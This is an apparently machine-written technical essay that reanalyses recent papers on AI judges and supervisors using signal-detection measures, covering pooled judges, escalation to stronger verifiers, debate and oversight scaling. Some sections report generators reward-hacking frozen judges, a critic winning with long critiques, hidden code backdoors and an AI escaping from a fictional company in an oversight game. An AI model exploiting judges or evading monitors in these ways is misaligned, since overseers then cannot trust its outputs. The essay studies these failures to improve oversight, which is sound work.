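Suppose a developer collects k impressions of each output, each with the same d'. The noise in each has a standard deviation of 1, and the noise in any two has a correlation of ρ (rho). Averaging leaves the distance between good and bad outputs unchanged at d', but reduces the noise. The variance of the average is the sum of k variances of 1 and k(k − 1) covariances of ρ, divided by k²:

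variance of the average = (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

Dividing the distance by the square root of this variance gives the pooling formula:

d' of the average = d' × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ))

As k grows, this approaches d'/√ρ and never exceeds it. The table starts from a d' of 1.

| Judgments averaged | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.73 | 1.46 | 1.22 | 1.07 |
| 5 | 2.24 | 1.67 | 1.29 | 1.09 |
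| 20 | 4.47 | 2.04 | 1.38 | 1.11 |
| No limit | No limit | 2.24 | 1.41 | 1.12 |

Doubling d' takes 4 judgments if their noise is independent and 16 if the correlation between their noise, ρ, is 0.2. If ρ is 0.25 or more, no number of judgments is enough. If ρ is 0.5, even unlimited copies of A would reach a d' of only 2.81, just short of B's 2.82.

The relevant correlation is between judgments of equally good outputs. The expression under the square root is the equivalent number of independent judges, the same quantity used in the studies of shared errors. In one of those studies, the three frontier judges were equivalent to 1.4 independent ones, so averaging their judgments would raise d' by about 19%. This figure is rough because the study measured correlations between wrong verdicts, not impressions.

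Averaging supervisors' impressions also works better than taking a majority vote, because a vote discards how strongly each supervisor leaned. With three independent copies of A, averaging would give a d' of 3.45, compared with 2.97 for a majority vote.

Adding a poor supervisor can lower resolution. If two supervisors make independent errors and have d' values of 2 and 0.5, the simple average of their impressions has a d' of 1.77, below the better supervisor's 2. Weighting each impression in proportion to its supervisor's d' gives 2.06, but the developer needs an answer key to find those weights.

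### Repetition, separate criteria and finer scores

Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, tried to improve a judge without training it. A language model usually judges an output by writing a single score. Before writing it, the model assigns a probability to every possible score, and their method averages the scores, weighted by these probabilities. If a model gives 55% to a score of 4 and 45% to a score of 5, the usual score is 4 and theirs is 4.45. They also repeated each evaluation and replaced one general question with three narrower ones: whether the attempt met the requirements, whether its output had the right form, and whether its logs were free of errors.

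They tested these changes on 200 attempts at Terminal-Bench V2, a set of long tasks that AI agents carry out through the command line. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash. Accuracy is how often it scored a successful attempt higher than a failed attempt at the same task.

| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Finer scores (from 1 level to 20) | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| Repetition (from 1 evaluation to 16) | 74.7% | about 77.5% |
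| Combining three criteria | 75.2% to 76.4% for each one alone | 78.3% |

Converting the pairwise accuracies gives a d' of 0.94 for one evaluation and 1.07 for the average of 16 repeated evaluations. The pooling formula produces that gain if ρ is about 0.76, and then even unlimited repetition would raise accuracy only to 77.7%. Kwok and colleagues also attribute the diminishing returns to correlated errors on the harder examples.

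Asking three different questions worked almost as well as asking the same one 16 times, presumably because different questions produce less similar mistakes. The gain from combining the three questions was equivalent to about 1.25 independent judgments, compared with 1.29 for the 16 repetitions. But with only 200 attempts, differences of about a point between the methods could be due to chance.

Some judges barely vary. In the restaurant study by Chen and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 changed their verdicts across three identical runs in about 1% of cases, compared with 17% for MiniMax M2.5. Repeating the question to either Claude model would therefore have achieved almost nothing.

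The case for finer scores is weaker than the reported accuracies make it look. Kwok and colleagues also report a signal-to-noise ratio, the average gap between the scores of successful and failed attempts divided by the standard deviation of that gap. If the impressions of the two attempts are independent and equally noisy, this ratio equals d'/√2, so its rise from 0.775 to 0.799 with finer scores means that d' rose only from 1.10 to 1.13. With bell-shaped noise, that increase would raise accuracy by less than one percentage point, whereas the reported gain was 4.4 points.

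Ties probably explain most of the difference. An ordinary judge gave both attempts the same score in 27% of pairs with a single evaluation, and in 5.5% with scores averaged over 16 evaluations. If a tie counts as a failure, breaking the remaining ties at random would add almost 3 percentage points without improving resolution.

Finer scores can still reveal a real preference in particular cases. For one pair of attempts to speed up a database query, an ordinary five-point judge scored the correct attempt higher 12 times in 100 and tied the two the other 88 times. Breaking those ties at random would have made the judge right about 56% of the time. The weighted average was right 69 times on the same five-point scale and 77 times on a 20-point scale.

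Asking a model for scores out of ten may gain a developer very little. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (Perez Tapia, Liu and Xue, 2026) cites a 2024 finding by Thonet and colleagues from ELITR-Bench, a test of AI systems that answer questions about meetings. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10, but compared with human scores, its ratings formed only three distinct groups: 1 to 2, 3 to 5, and 6 to 10. Perez Tapia and colleagues therefore used a scale from 0 to 2.

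A score with only three real levels can still keep most of a judge's d'. If impressions follow bell curves and d' is small, two well-placed levels keep about 80% of d', three keep 90%, and five keep 96%. More levels cannot add information that the judge lacks. The ELITR-Bench groups are poorly placed for choosing among good answers, however, because everything from 6 to 10 falls into one group.

These improvements helped a weak judge select work by stronger models. GPT-5.5 completed 83.1% of the Terminal-Bench tasks in one attempt. Gemini 2.5 Flash raised this to 86.5% by choosing among five attempts, while a perfect judge would have reached 92.1%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs, Gemini chose among attempts by three different models and raised success from 76.1% to 78.2%, out of a possible 84.4%. It captured 38% of the available improvement on Terminal-Bench and 25% on SWE-bench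 Verified.

Increasing resolution this way requires more evaluations. In these experiments, every comparison of two attempts used three criteria with eight repetitions each, or 24 evaluations. Comparing all pairs among 20 attempts would take 190 comparisons, or 4,560 evaluations. Kwok and colleagues reduce this number with a tournament. Each attempt is first compared with two others, and the attempts that do best become reference points with which all the rest are compared. With three reference points, 20 attempts need 74 comparisons, or 1,776 evaluations.

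### Better evidence and new instructions

New instructions take less effort than extra judgments, but they mostly affect strictness (c) rather than resolution (d'). In *Represented but misread*, where models judged whether a person or an AI had written a text, swapping the order of the two possible answers moved c by 0.78 on average and d' by only 0.16, in no consistent direction. Across 14 comparisons in which no rate was too extreme for a shift to show, attempts to change the models' bias reliably moved c in all 14 but d' in only 3.

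Better evidence can affect resolution. When Chen and colleagues added restaurant names to the reviews, their overseers rejected fewer good recommendations. With the most detailed account of the recommender's checking, the names raised the corrected d' from 0.7 to 2.0 for Qwen3-Next and from 2.2 to 2.9 for Gemma.

A change in strictness could explain part of this, because neither model accepted any bad recommendations in the test, and a small rise in false acceptances could have gone unnoticed. But the names gave the overseers information they had often said they lacked, and a developer can add such labels with almost no effort.

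### Sending doubtful cases to a stronger supervisor

A developer who can use a strong supervisor on only some outputs has to decide which ones. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a policy with two thresholds. A weak verifier gives each output a score from 0 to 1. The system accepts outputs that score above the upper threshold, rejects those below the lower one, and sends the rest to a strong verifier, whose verdict it follows.

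They prove that a policy of this form is optimal if the scores are calibrated, meaning that among outputs with a score of 0.7, for example, 70% are good. Let the cost of one strong check be 1, the cost of accepting a bad output be a, and the cost of rejecting a good one be b. For an output with score w, the expected costs are:

- a(1 − w) for accepting it
- b × w for rejecting it
- 1 for sending it to the strong verifier

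The best policy is to take whichever action has the lowest expected loss. If a is 10 and b is 4, this means accepting outputs above 0.9, rejecting those below 0.25 and checking everything in between.

Calibration alone does not reduce how many outputs the strong verifier has to check. Suppose half of all outputs are good and the weak verifier gives every output a score of 0.5. Its scores are perfectly calibrated, but its d' is 0 and the system has to send everything to the strong verifier. Kiyani and colleagues call the missing property sharpness, which is how often the scores are close to 0 or 1. A calibrated verifier can be sharp only if it can tell good outputs from bad ones, or if nearly all outputs are good or nearly all are bad.

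The table shows what these costs imply for calibrated weak verifiers of different resolution, assuming half the outputs are good and the bell curves are equally wide.

| d' of the weak verifier | Outputs sent to the strong verifier | Bad outputs accepted unchecked | Good outputs rejected unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98% | under 0.1% | 0.7% |
| 1.0 | 81% | 0.3% | 5.5% |
| 1.99 (A) | 40% | 1.8% | 6.1% |
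| 2.82 (B) | 18% | 1.4% | 3.6% |

With a strong verifier that makes no mistakes, the procedure built around A accepts 93.9% of good outputs and 1.8% of bad ones. Its d' is about 3.6, compared with 1.99 for A alone, but it needs the strong verifier to check 40% of outputs. A verifier with a d' of 0.5 saves almost no strong checks.

Real scores are often poorly calibrated, so Kiyani and colleagues designed an algorithm that adjusts both lines as it runs. The developer sets a target for each error rate. When the strong verifier finds a bad output that the weak verifier scored above the upper line, the algorithm raises that line. When it finds a bad output that scored below the upper line, the algorithm lowers the line slightly. The algorithm also sends a small random share of the confident cases to the strong verifier, because mistakes among them would otherwise go undetected. Kiyani and colleagues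 prove that both error rates stay close to their targets over a long enough run, however poor the weak verifier is.

They tested the algorithm on small Sudoku puzzles that GPT-4o-mini solved one digit at a time. DeepSeek-Chat was the weak verifier, and a program with access to the solution was the strong one.

| Policy | Puzzles solved | Strong checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Weak verifier only | 33.6% | 0 |
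| Both error targets at 10% | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| Both error targets at 5% | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| Both error targets at 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Strong verifier only | 44.2% | 5.32 |

With 1% targets, the system solved almost as many puzzles as with the strong verifier alone and used 46% fewer strong checks.

The system saved fewer strong checks where the weak verifier had less resolution. On competition math problems, the weak verifier's AUC fell from 0.88 on easy problems to 0.84 on medium ones and 0.74 on hard ones, which correspond to d' values of 1.7, 1.4 and 0.9. On the hard problems, the system reached 60% accuracy with 2 strong checks per problem, compared with 63.5% with 2.8 when it checked everything.

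The easy problems also show that a badly calibrated verifier can be useful. GPT-4o-mini solved 92.2% of them, so a verifier that gave every solution a score of 0.92 would have had a mean squared error of 0.072, lower than DeepSeek-Chat's 0.089. But the constant score would have had an AUC of only 0.5, compared with 0.88 for DeepSeek-Chat. A developer with an answer key can fix poor calibration by relabeling the scores, though this can't fix a lack of resolution. For example, if 90% of outputs that score 0.6 are good, the developer can read 0.6 as 0.9.

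A two-line policy fails if the weak verifier is confidently wrong. Qwen3-Next reported an average confidence of 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a good restaurant recommendation, and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one. Gemma's averages were 75.6 for wrong rejections and 91.3 for correct acceptances. A developer could therefore use confidence to decide which of Gemma's rejections to check, but not which of Qwen's.

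The guarantees also cover only average error rates. If 2% of bad outputs share a recognizable flaw that the weak verifier never detects, the system could accept nearly all of those outputs and still meet a 5% error target.

### Critics and debates

A stronger model can also help a weak judge by giving it arguments. In a debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed as an oversight method in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge decides between them. The usual comparison is consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer. In early results reviewed in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. When Kenton and colleagues tested weak judges without such hidden evidence in 2024, debate did not consistently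 beat letting the judge answer directly.

Those experiments mostly report accuracy, which can be high even when the judge exercises no oversight. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes a judge that believes whatever an AI system says. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time on a sample of school math problems, so this judge would be over 90% accurate with a d' of 0.

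They propose measuring how much better an AI system does when it argues for the truth than when it argues for a false answer. If the judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 after hearing a case for it, and the false answer 0.6 after hearing a case for that, the "agent score difference" is log(0.8) − log(0.6), or 0.29. It is zero for the judge who believes everything.

The agent score difference still depends on both the judge's resolution and its strictness. If we treat acceptance rates as the judge's probabilities, the difference equals the logarithm of T/F, the ratio of the true to the false acceptance rate. This is 1.66 for A and 1.16 for B, although B has the higher d'. The experiments used a version based on squared errors, which simplifies to 2(T − F) and gives both A and B 1.36. Both versions measure the incentive to be honest at the judge's current strictness, and that incentive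 could improve if the judge became more or less strict.

In a small test with 100 math questions and GPT-4o-mini as the judge, debate scored higher than the alternatives. Consultancy, where the judge could question the consultant, scored lower than the judge working alone. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that the conversation made this judge easier to manipulate.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports enough detail to separate resolution from strictness. A strong model proposed an answer to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A second copy of the model, acting as a critic, could agree or disagree with the answer, and a weaker model, the judge, then accepted or rejected it. In the consultancy condition, the judge heard only the proposer's defense. The table shows d' with c in brackets, calculated from the published error rates.

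| Judge (proposer and critic), task | Answer alone | With proposer's defense | With debate | Critic's own d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (Gemini 3.1 Pro), puzzles | 1.3 (−0.3) | 2.1 (−1.0) | 3.2 (−0.9) | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Opus 4.6), puzzles | 0.6 (−0.1) | 1.1 (−1.1) | 2.1 (−1.0) | 1.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B (Qwen3.5-122B), code | 1.1 (−0.9) | 1.4 (−1.0) | 2.1 (−0.6) | 2.3 |
| gpt-oss-20B (gpt-oss-120B), code | 1.8 (−0.7) | 1.7 (−0.6) | 1.8 (−0.7) | 1.6 |
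| Qwen3-4B (Qwen3.5-35B), code | 1.3 (−0.2) | 1.3 (−0.4) | 1.4 (−0.5) | 1.3 |

For the first three judges, debate raised d' by 0.7 to 1.1 compared with the proposer's defense alone, while c changed much less, so the gain looks like an increase in resolution. On the puzzles, the proposer's defense helped the judges recognize correct answers, which raised d', but it also made them much more lenient. Claude Opus 4.5 accepted 40% of wrong answers when it saw only the answer and 70% after hearing the defense.

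These figures are rough for the puzzles, because there were only 120 puzzles and the judges made very few false rejections. The margin of error on d' is around ±0.8 for the puzzles, compared with about ±0.2 for code. The study's own tests, which used a different performance measure, found a significant benefit for all three pairs.

The last two judges gained almost nothing, and their critics had little or no more resolution than they did. These judges also checked less when they had a critic. gpt-oss-20B did its own verification in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% of those with one. The study concludes that debate helps if the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checks the critic's objections. It tested only five pairs of models, so this is more a hypothesis than an established rule.

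In the three successful pairs, the judge's d' ended up close to the critic's, so a developer who could trust the critic might use its verdict directly. A developer would keep the judge because the critic may not be trustworthy, but these experiments used critics with no incentive to mislead.

Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Adding rebuttals changed at most 6% of the verdicts in the successful pairs. They also accounted for most of the added cost. With the smallest judge, a single critique raised the cost per problem from 0.9 to 1.2 cents, and a full debate raised it to 3.3 cents.

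Better judges and better prompts can replace some of this help. On the study's performance measure, which runs from 0 to 1, Qwen3.5-35B scored 0.66 judging alone and 0.85 with a single critique. The larger Qwen3.5-122B scored 0.80 alone. Removing instructions that told the smaller judge to be skeptical raised its score alone to 0.75, so some of the apparent benefit of debate came from comparing it with a badly instructed judge.

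Carro and colleagues tested human judges as well as models. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. By design, about half began with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debates, but did not improve after consultancy (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

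The participants' d' rose from −0.3 to 0.3. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, which would put the 95% interval for accuracy after the debate at about 48% to 68%. The result is good evidence that debate corrected some mistaken beliefs, but weaker evidence that people could then tell true statements from false ones, since the interval includes the 50% expected from guessing. Combining several people's judgments in a weighted vote worked better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

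Carro and colleagues found no such pattern for models. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop was not statistically significant. No method they tried for combining models' judgments significantly improved accuracy. When identical models discussed a case, a judge that alone had the right answer gave it up more often than a judge that alone had the wrong answer corrected it. Discussion can therefore make judges' errors more correlated, which, by the pooling formula, reduces the benefit of using several judges.

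A debate experiment could measure resolution directly by treating each claim as a separate item. The judge would rate how likely each claim is to be true and how confident it is in that rating. Using an answer key, the researchers would calculate d' and c, and could also calculate meta-d', which measures how well a judge's confidence separates its own right and wrong verdicts. Meta-d' has the same units as d', and the two are equal if the judge's confidence reflects all the information behind its verdicts. If meta-d' were much lower than d', the developer could not rely on the judge to recognize which claims it should pass to a stronger supervisor.

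## Does resolution hold up as the supervised system gets stronger?

A developer can measure d' only on outputs that already exist, but usually wants the supervisor to judge the next model's outputs too. If that model's mistakes are subtler, d' will be lower, and the size of the drop matters for all three positions on oversight.

If resolution limits what oversight can achieve, each new model with subtler mistakes lowers that limit. The argument that a student can surpass its supervisor also weakens, because a supervisor that accepts most of a new model's bad outputs will teach the student to accept them. If a developer can raise resolution by combining independent judgments, it will need more of them as d' falls. Restoring a d' of 2 takes four judgments if it has fallen to 1, and 16 if it has fallen to 0.5.

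### Fifteen models judging one another

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models answer problems and judge the answers. Fourteen were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other was GPT-4o. The problems came from 12 benchmarks and covered mathematics (2,347 problems), general knowledge (1,196) and reasoning about texts (901). Each model answered every problem 64 times. The share of its answers that were correct measured its ability, and the share of correct answers to a problem, averaged across models, measured how easy the problem was. Without the answer key, every model then judged up to eight answers per problem from each model, half of them correct where possible.

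Verifiers accepted more of the correct answers to easier problems (a higher true acceptance rate), but the share of wrong answers they rejected showed no consistent trend with difficulty. Many verifiers solved the problem themselves and compared results, which fails when the problem is too hard for them. In one case, GPT-4o calculated a probability as 1/5 and so rejected the correct answer, 1/3. In 39% of its false rejections on hard problems, its own solution contained a mistake.

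The generator's ability mainly affected the false acceptance rate. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers to math problems when Llama-3.1-8B wrote them, but 83% when the much stronger Qwen3-32B did.

Converting these figures to d' also requires the true acceptance rates, which the paper shows only as colors in a chart. It describes them as mostly above 70% and close to 100% for the strongest generators. As an illustration, suppose Qwen2.5-72B accepted 90% of Llama's correct answers, which gives a d' of 1.75. Its d' for Qwen3-32B's answers then depends on how many of the correct ones it accepted:

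| Assumed true acceptance rate for Qwen3-32B | d' |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.33 |
| 95% | 0.69 |
| 98% | 1.10 |
| 99.7% | 1.79 |

So d' fell unless the verifier accepted almost every correct answer. If it accepted 98% of them, c also fell, from −0.4 to −1.5. The verifier may have kept exactly the same standard, even though this change looks like a large increase in leniency. In that case, Qwen3-32B's wrong answers would have looked better to the verifier than Llama's by 1.4 standard deviations, and its correct answers by 0.8, so more of both would have met the standard. A developer could recover part of the loss by raising the threshold. With the threshold midway between the average ratings of good and bad outputs, a verifier with a d' of 1.10 accepts 71% of good outputs and 29% of bad ones.

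Even without the missing rates, the false acceptance rate of 83% limits how much selection can help. Selection multiplies the odds of a good output by the ratio T/F, which cannot exceed 1.2 even if the verifier accepts every correct answer. If 60% of the generator's answers were correct, rejection sampling at this verifier's usual threshold would raise that to 64% at most.

Zhou and colleagues think weak generators make more surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, getting basic arithmetic wrong or never giving a final answer. Strong generators more often make one early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it. In a test of this explanation, GPT-4.1-mini checked about 99,000 wrong answers for surface errors and found fewer in those from stronger generators. This supports the explanation, although GPT-4.1-mini may overlook more errors in stronger generators'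 answers, which would exaggerate the trend.

The fall in error detection also appeared with two other prompts, with the larger Qwen3-235B as the verifier, and with two verifiers that reasoned at length before deciding.

### When a better verifier does not help

More capable verifiers were generally better judges, but this depended on the problem. On problems of medium difficulty, a verifier's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on correct and wrong answers) rose steadily with its ability to solve them. On hard math problems, balanced accuracy leveled off at about 65%, which corresponds to a d' of about 0.8 if the two kinds of error are equally common. On hard problems in the other two subjects, it barely rose.

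On some hard multiple-choice questions, verifiers did worse than chance. Suppose a question has three options and the verifier always picks the same wrong one. If it accepts only answers that match its own, it will reject every correct answer and, if wrong answers are split evenly between the two wrong options, accept half of the wrong ones. With ten options and the same even split, it would accept only about a ninth of the wrong answers, so its performance would be much closer to chance.

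Zhou and colleagues also compared how much accuracy improved when GPT-4o and the far smaller Qwen2.5-7B filtered out answers they judged wrong. The two verifiers gave similar improvements when problems were very easy or very hard, and when the generator was strong. But in these cases neither helped much, typically adding 10 percentage points or less. On easy problems there were few errors to remove, on hard ones neither verifier could reliably recognize a correct answer, and with strong generators both accepted many of the errors. So a cheaper verifier that matches a more expensive one isn't necessarily good enough, since the expensive one may not be helping much either.

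Filtering also reduced the advantage of stronger generators. On one set of 181 math problems, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 percentage points more accurate than Gemma2-9B before GPT-4o filtered their answers, but only 2.5 points more accurate afterwards. A better generator can therefore lose some of its advantage under a fixed supervisor, because the supervisor removes fewer of the better generator's errors.

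### Newer models

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect with more capable models. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions to problems from recent mathematics competitions, and human experts labeled each of the 1,860 steps in 200 solutions. When the same three models judged the steps, Claude Sonnet 4's errors were the easiest for all three to catch. Claude was also the weakest generator, with only 4 of its 72 solutions entirely correct.

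But the hardest errors to catch came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though GPT-5 wrote more solutions that were fully correct. A generator's ability therefore does not completely determine how easy its errors are to catch.

The published summary scores determine each verifier's two rates, but not which is which. The table assumes that the higher one is the true acceptance rate, which fits the paper's finding that weak verifiers accept nearly everything. The d' values are the same either way.

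| Verifier | Good steps accepted | Bad steps accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 21% | 2.4 | −0.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 21% | 2.0 | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 95% | 38% | 1.9 | −0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 56% | 1.8 | −1.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 86% | 1.0 | −1.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98% | 90% | 0.9 | −1.7 |

Claude Sonnet 4 accepted far more bad steps than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but their d' values are close, so most of the difference comes from how strict they were. GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B had less resolution and were more lenient. These figures combine steps from all three generators, and steps in the same solution are not independent, so small differences in d' mean little.

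More computation could still increase resolution on this work, depending on how the verifier used it. Letting gpt-oss-20B reason for longer raised its balanced F1 score from 60 to 71. This score is high only if a verifier does well on both good and bad steps. Taking a majority vote among up to 16 quick judgments hardly changed the score.

Supervisors can also have useful resolution when they are much less capable than the generator. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5% of the logic puzzles, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it judged, solved 62.5%. Flash's unaided d' was still about 1.3. Qwen3.5-35B had a d' of about 1.1 on programming problems, where it was only about 9 percentage points behind the model it judged. A gap in problem-solving ability is therefore a poor substitute for measuring d', though these estimates are rough and the tasks differ,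 since a proposed solution to a puzzle may be easy to check even if the puzzle is hard to solve.

### Generators trained against the supervisor

A generator's errors can become harder to detect even if it does not become more capable. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen models to solve school math problems, rewarding them with the verdicts of frozen language-model judges. Wang initially set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of correct answers. Within 150 steps, the share of wrong answers accepted by the best judge, Qwen2.5-7B, rose from 16% to 47% for the smaller generator and from 22% to 54% for the larger one. With the other judges, this share reached 76% to 99%.

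The generators' accuracy on new problems did not detectably improve. When Wang rewarded the larger generator for correct answers instead, its accuracy rose by about 5 percentage points. Qwen2.5-7B accepted one wrong answer to a word problem that was correct until the last line, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31.

Wang also asked whether the judge's ability or its lead over the generator matters more. Across 12 combinations of judge and generator, a higher initial AUC went with less exploitation late in training (a rank correlation of −0.69). The correlation between exploitation and the judge's lead was weaker (−0.30) and could have been due to chance. But 12 combinations were too few to establish that the two correlations differ.

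Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied a larger pair of models at Google DeepMind. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition math, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth fell steadily during training. This correlation depends on both resolution and the base rate, but changes in the base rate probably explain little of the fall. For supervisor A, a rise in the base rate from 65% to 75% would lower the correlation only from 0.66 to 0.63.

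When a critic trained alongside the generator and pointed out flaws, the correlation stayed stable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when training used the correct answers. The critic had to keep its comments short, because in early experiments without a word limit it learned to win by writing long critiques, which the judge favored.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect rewards, concludes that measuring a learned verifier's accuracy once is not enough, because the verifier becomes less accurate as the model being trained changes. A developer therefore has to measure d' again during training, using the model's latest outputs.

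### Oversight as a contest

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured oversight with Elo ratings, which come from chess. They had up to 14 language models play both the overseer, called the Guard, and the system trying to defeat it, called Houdini. There were four games:

- In Mafia, five villagers (the Guards) try to identify a hidden killer.
- In Debate, a judge (the Guard) decides which of two debaters is right.
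- In Backdoor Code, Houdini hides a malfunction in a program and the Guard looks for it.
- In Wargames, an AI system tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it.

Each model received one rating as a Guard and another as Houdini in each game. The ratings predict how often the Guard wins:

P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating)/400))

The Guard wins 50% of the time if the ratings are equal, 24% if Houdini is 200 points ahead, and 9% if Houdini is 400 points ahead. This is the Rasch model in different units, with Houdini's rating in place of difficulty.

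Engels and colleagues then related these ratings to each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies. They expected the game ratings to stay flat at first, then rise with general ability, then level off, because models below some level of ability cannot play the game at all and models above another level already play as well as possible. The ratings in a simple counting game followed this whole pattern.

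The slopes varied across the four oversight games. In Debate and Wargames, more capable models were better Guards but hardly better Houdinis. In Mafia, they improved in both roles, but more as Guards. In Backdoor Code, they improved more as Houdinis.

A developer might also use a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks a stronger one still. The chain works only if every step succeeds. Suppose a Guard has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable Houdini, and ratings in the game rise one for one with general ability. If the target is 400 points more capable than the first Guard, a single step succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. With three equal steps, all three succeed 56% of the time.

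Engels and colleagues estimated the success rate with the best number of steps for a gap of 400 points in general ability:

| Game | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate isn't comparable with the others, because a judge who guesses is right in half of all single debates. All four figures are extrapolated from fitted lines, and they assume that the steps are independent and that every model that passes a check can be trusted with the next check.

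An Elo gap describes a contest, so unlike d' it also reflects Houdini's skill at producing a harmful output in the first place. In Backdoor Code, more capable Houdinis won more often because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely to escape detection, so the Elo gap could grow without any loss of resolution. The Backdoor Code result also limits how far we can generalize the findings of Zhou and colleagues, which concern honest mistakes and not deliberate ones. But the backdoors were simple, and people would often have found them obvious.

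An Elo rating does not separate resolution from strictness. The Guards in Backdoor Code judged only programs with working backdoors, so a Guard that flagged every program would have caught every backdoor.

### Why measured resolution might fall

A stronger generator makes fewer errors, which limits how much a supervisor can improve accuracy even if d' stays the same. Selecting outputs with supervisor A raises accuracy from 30% to 69% for a weaker generator, but only from 95% to 99% for a stronger one, so developers can't tell from the improvement whether resolution has changed.

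d' is also harder to measure when the generator makes fewer errors. With 500 good and 500 bad outputs, the 95% interval for A's d' is 1.99 ± 0.19. If the generator is right 97% of the time, 1,000 outputs include only 30 bad ones, and the interval widens to ± 0.55.

The errors that remain as generators improve are also disproportionately the ones that are hard to detect. A new generator might make the same kinds of error as the old one in forms that are harder to spot, or it might have stopped making the kinds that were easy to spot. A developer can predict the fall in d' only in the second case, by measuring d' separately for each kind of error on the old generator's outputs.

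Zhou and colleagues calculated false acceptance rates only on problems that every generator got wrong at least once, and gave each generator equal weight on each problem. Differences in the problems therefore can't explain the result, but the errors can still differ. For example, a weak model may fail 60 of 64 attempts at a problem in many different ways, while a strong model fails only one.

Mistakes in the answer key can produce the same pattern even if the supervisor hasn't changed. Suppose the key is wrong for 20 of 1,000 problems, and the supervisor accepts 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, whichever generator wrote them. A weak generator that is right half the time gives about 510 answers that the key marks wrong, of which 10 are actually right, so the supervisor's measured false acceptance rate is 31%. A strong generator that is right 97% of the time gives about 50 answers that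 the key marks wrong, of which about 20 are actually right, so the measured rate rises to 54%.

Restricting the comparison to problems that every generator got wrong would not help, because a capable generator's right answers are marked wrong whenever the answer key is wrong. Zhou and colleagues used several methods to recognize correct answers in unusual formats, but these cannot correct the key. Wang checked 300 apparent false acceptances and found that the program had misread the answer in 17 of them. Twelve of those 17 came from the pairing of the larger generator with the best judge.

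The hardest tasks may have no answer key. Experts took over 500 hours to label the 200 solutions in *Hard2Verify*, or more than 2.5 hours each, even though they had official solutions to consult. If a generator were wrong 3% of the time, finding 100 bad outputs would mean checking about 3,300, which would take over 8,000 hours at that rate.

### A grid of supervisors and generators

A researcher can separate most of these explanations by having several supervisors judge the same good and bad outputs from several generators, then calculating d' and c for each supervisor-generator pair.

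| Explanation for a fall in d' | What the grid would show |
|---|---|
| The new generator's errors are subtler for everyone | Every supervisor's d' falls by the same proportion |
| Some supervisors are too weak for the new generator | The weakest supervisors lose the largest proportion |
| The supervisor and generator make the same mistakes | d' is lower for related models than for unrelated ones of equal ability |
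| The mix of errors has changed | Overall d' falls, but d' for each kind of error does not |
| The answer key contains mistakes | d' recovers when experts correct the labels |

The first row follows from the item-response formula, in which a smaller quality gap multiplies every supervisor's d' by the same number. Four judges in Wang's experiments rated both generators before training, which provides a small test. These d' values come from the published AUCs.

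| Judge | d' on the 0.5B generator | d' on the 1.5B generator | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.91 | 0.65 | 29% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.01 | 0.73 | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.43 | 1.23 | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.70 | 1.61 | 5% |

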